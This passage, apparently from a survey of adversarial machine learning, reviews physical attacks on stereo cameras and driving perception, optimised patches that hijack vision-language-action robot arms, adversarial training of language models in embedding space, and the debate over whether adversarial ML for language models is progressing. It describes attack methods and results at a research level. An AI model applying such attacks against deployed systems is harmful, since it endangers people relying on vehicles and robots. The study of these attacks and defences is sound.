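Other attacks alter the object or the camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a computed camouflage that blends an object into the background of a stereo camera's depth map, and reports that a full driving system then missed obstacles. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that a scratched cover over one lens of a stereo camera can create a false surface much closer than the real one. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), printed camouflage had success rates of 65.71% to 72.76%, depending on the type of model attacked, but the target was a 1:18 scale replica of a car.

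Norm balls around camera images cover few of the 20 attacks on vehicle perception listed in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026). Some of these attacks send false signals to radar or laser sensors and so don't involve an image. Even a modest printed patch lies far outside the usual budgets. If a patch of 42 by 42 pixels changes every colour value by half the brightness range, its ℓ2 length is about 36, while common ImageNet budgets are 2 or 3. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.5, about 32 times the usual ImageNet budget.

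### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the beginning of a task and then has to leave one fixed patch in view. The attack uses the model's attention to choose where to put the patch. It then designs a pattern that draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and makes the arm's path curve more sharply.

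In four groups of simulated tasks, the robot failed 72% to 90% of the time when the attacker had seen the first 40 frames, and 33% to 83% of the time after only ten. Patches also substantially reduced task success on a real robot. The attacker could query the model and needed information from inside it.

These models also fail without an attack, so an attack's failure rate needs a baseline. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that, in simulation, the robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised one. An optimised patch raised this to 79.3% under physical conditions with only black-box access, and to 100% with full access. About half of the 79.3% would have occurred with any patch. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that random patches increase failures. An optimised patch can also control where the robot moves. When a real arm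 was putting bread in a basket, the patch sent it to a position the attacker had chosen and held it there. The arm resumed its task when the patch was removed.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a single printed patch that works against several kinds of robot model. The attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by placing the patch on or near it.

### Norm balls inside language models

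Models that combine vision and language take pixels as input, so adversarial training applies directly to their image encoders. It made CLIP and LLaVA more robust, as described earlier, but the fine-tuned CLIP was attacked with a budget of only 1/255, and the most robust LLaVA required adversarial training during web-scale pretraining.

Text is harder because nobody can change a word by 1%. A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers can perturb that instead. If $e(x)$ stands for the embeddings of a text $x$, the training problem has the same form as for images:

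$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,e(x)+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Researchers can also add δ to the activations of a later layer, which is called latent adversarial training. Either way, the attack can follow gradients, and each step takes less compute at a later layer because it skips the earlier ones.

The ball no longer describes what an attacker can do, though. If the nearest embedding of any other word is at a distance of 1 and ε is 0.3, the ball around the original text contains no other text. A model could be robust everywhere inside the ball and still fail when someone swaps one word for a synonym. It could also fail at points inside the ball that don't correspond to any text. With images, by contrast, almost every point in the ball is close to an image an attacker could submit. Training on perturbed embeddings or activations may still make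 a model more stable, but only tests with real text can show whether it has.

### Is the field making progress?

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when it moved from image classifiers to language models. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

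Their example of "unlearning" shows the problem of definition. The term once meant removing the influence of one training example, for which exact methods exist. With language models, it can mean removing all the information a model holds about a book, which may come from reviews and encyclopaedias as well as the book itself. Researchers who attack a language model's safeguards usually set no limit on the input, because an unwanted output counts as a failure whatever caused it.

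The problems are harder to solve because text is discrete, so gradients are a poor guide to the worst input. Defenders also lack a bounded set of changes to train against or prove guarantees for. Rando and colleagues include latent adversarial training among the defences whose security nobody can quantify. Evaluation is harder because people or other models have to judge the outputs, and companies often update their models without announcing it.

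Research on images supports much of this argument. Even with a precise limit on the perturbation and a simple measure of success, researchers repeatedly published defences that only hid the gradient. If researchers make such errors where anyone can check the answer, they probably make them more often where success is a matter of judgement.

But the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from about 46% to 75% between 2017 and 2025, and scores on ImageNet rose more steeply. Rando and colleagues are right that the problem remains unsolved, but these gains are large and held up under strong standard attacks. Most of them came from more data and larger networks rather than new defensive ideas, so it's unclear how much we can learn from them about problems without a norm ball.

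Defining the problem precisely did not guarantee that the definition was useful. About 7% of CIFAR-10 test images no longer clearly showed their original class after AutoAttack had altered them, and few real attackers keep their changes within a norm ball. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They respond that papers should state whether they aim to study a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A study of a real vulnerability can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly, but scientific understanding requires smaller problems with formal rules.

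They also argue that if researchers cannot make progress on formal problems, there is little hope for the less well-defined ones. That doesn't always follow, because robust accuracy requires a model working alone to answer correctly at every point in the ball, whereas a deployed system can limit queries, combine several sensors or ask a person to check. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers with full knowledge of a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so blocking a user after several suspicious inputs could stop many of them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that an attacker must all get past.

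Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems reduce harm, but object that the systems' complexity and secrecy make rigorous testing difficult. The history of image defences gives this objection some weight. Outside researchers found most of the false claims of robustness because they had the code and could run their own attacks, which the buyer of a closed system usually cannot do.
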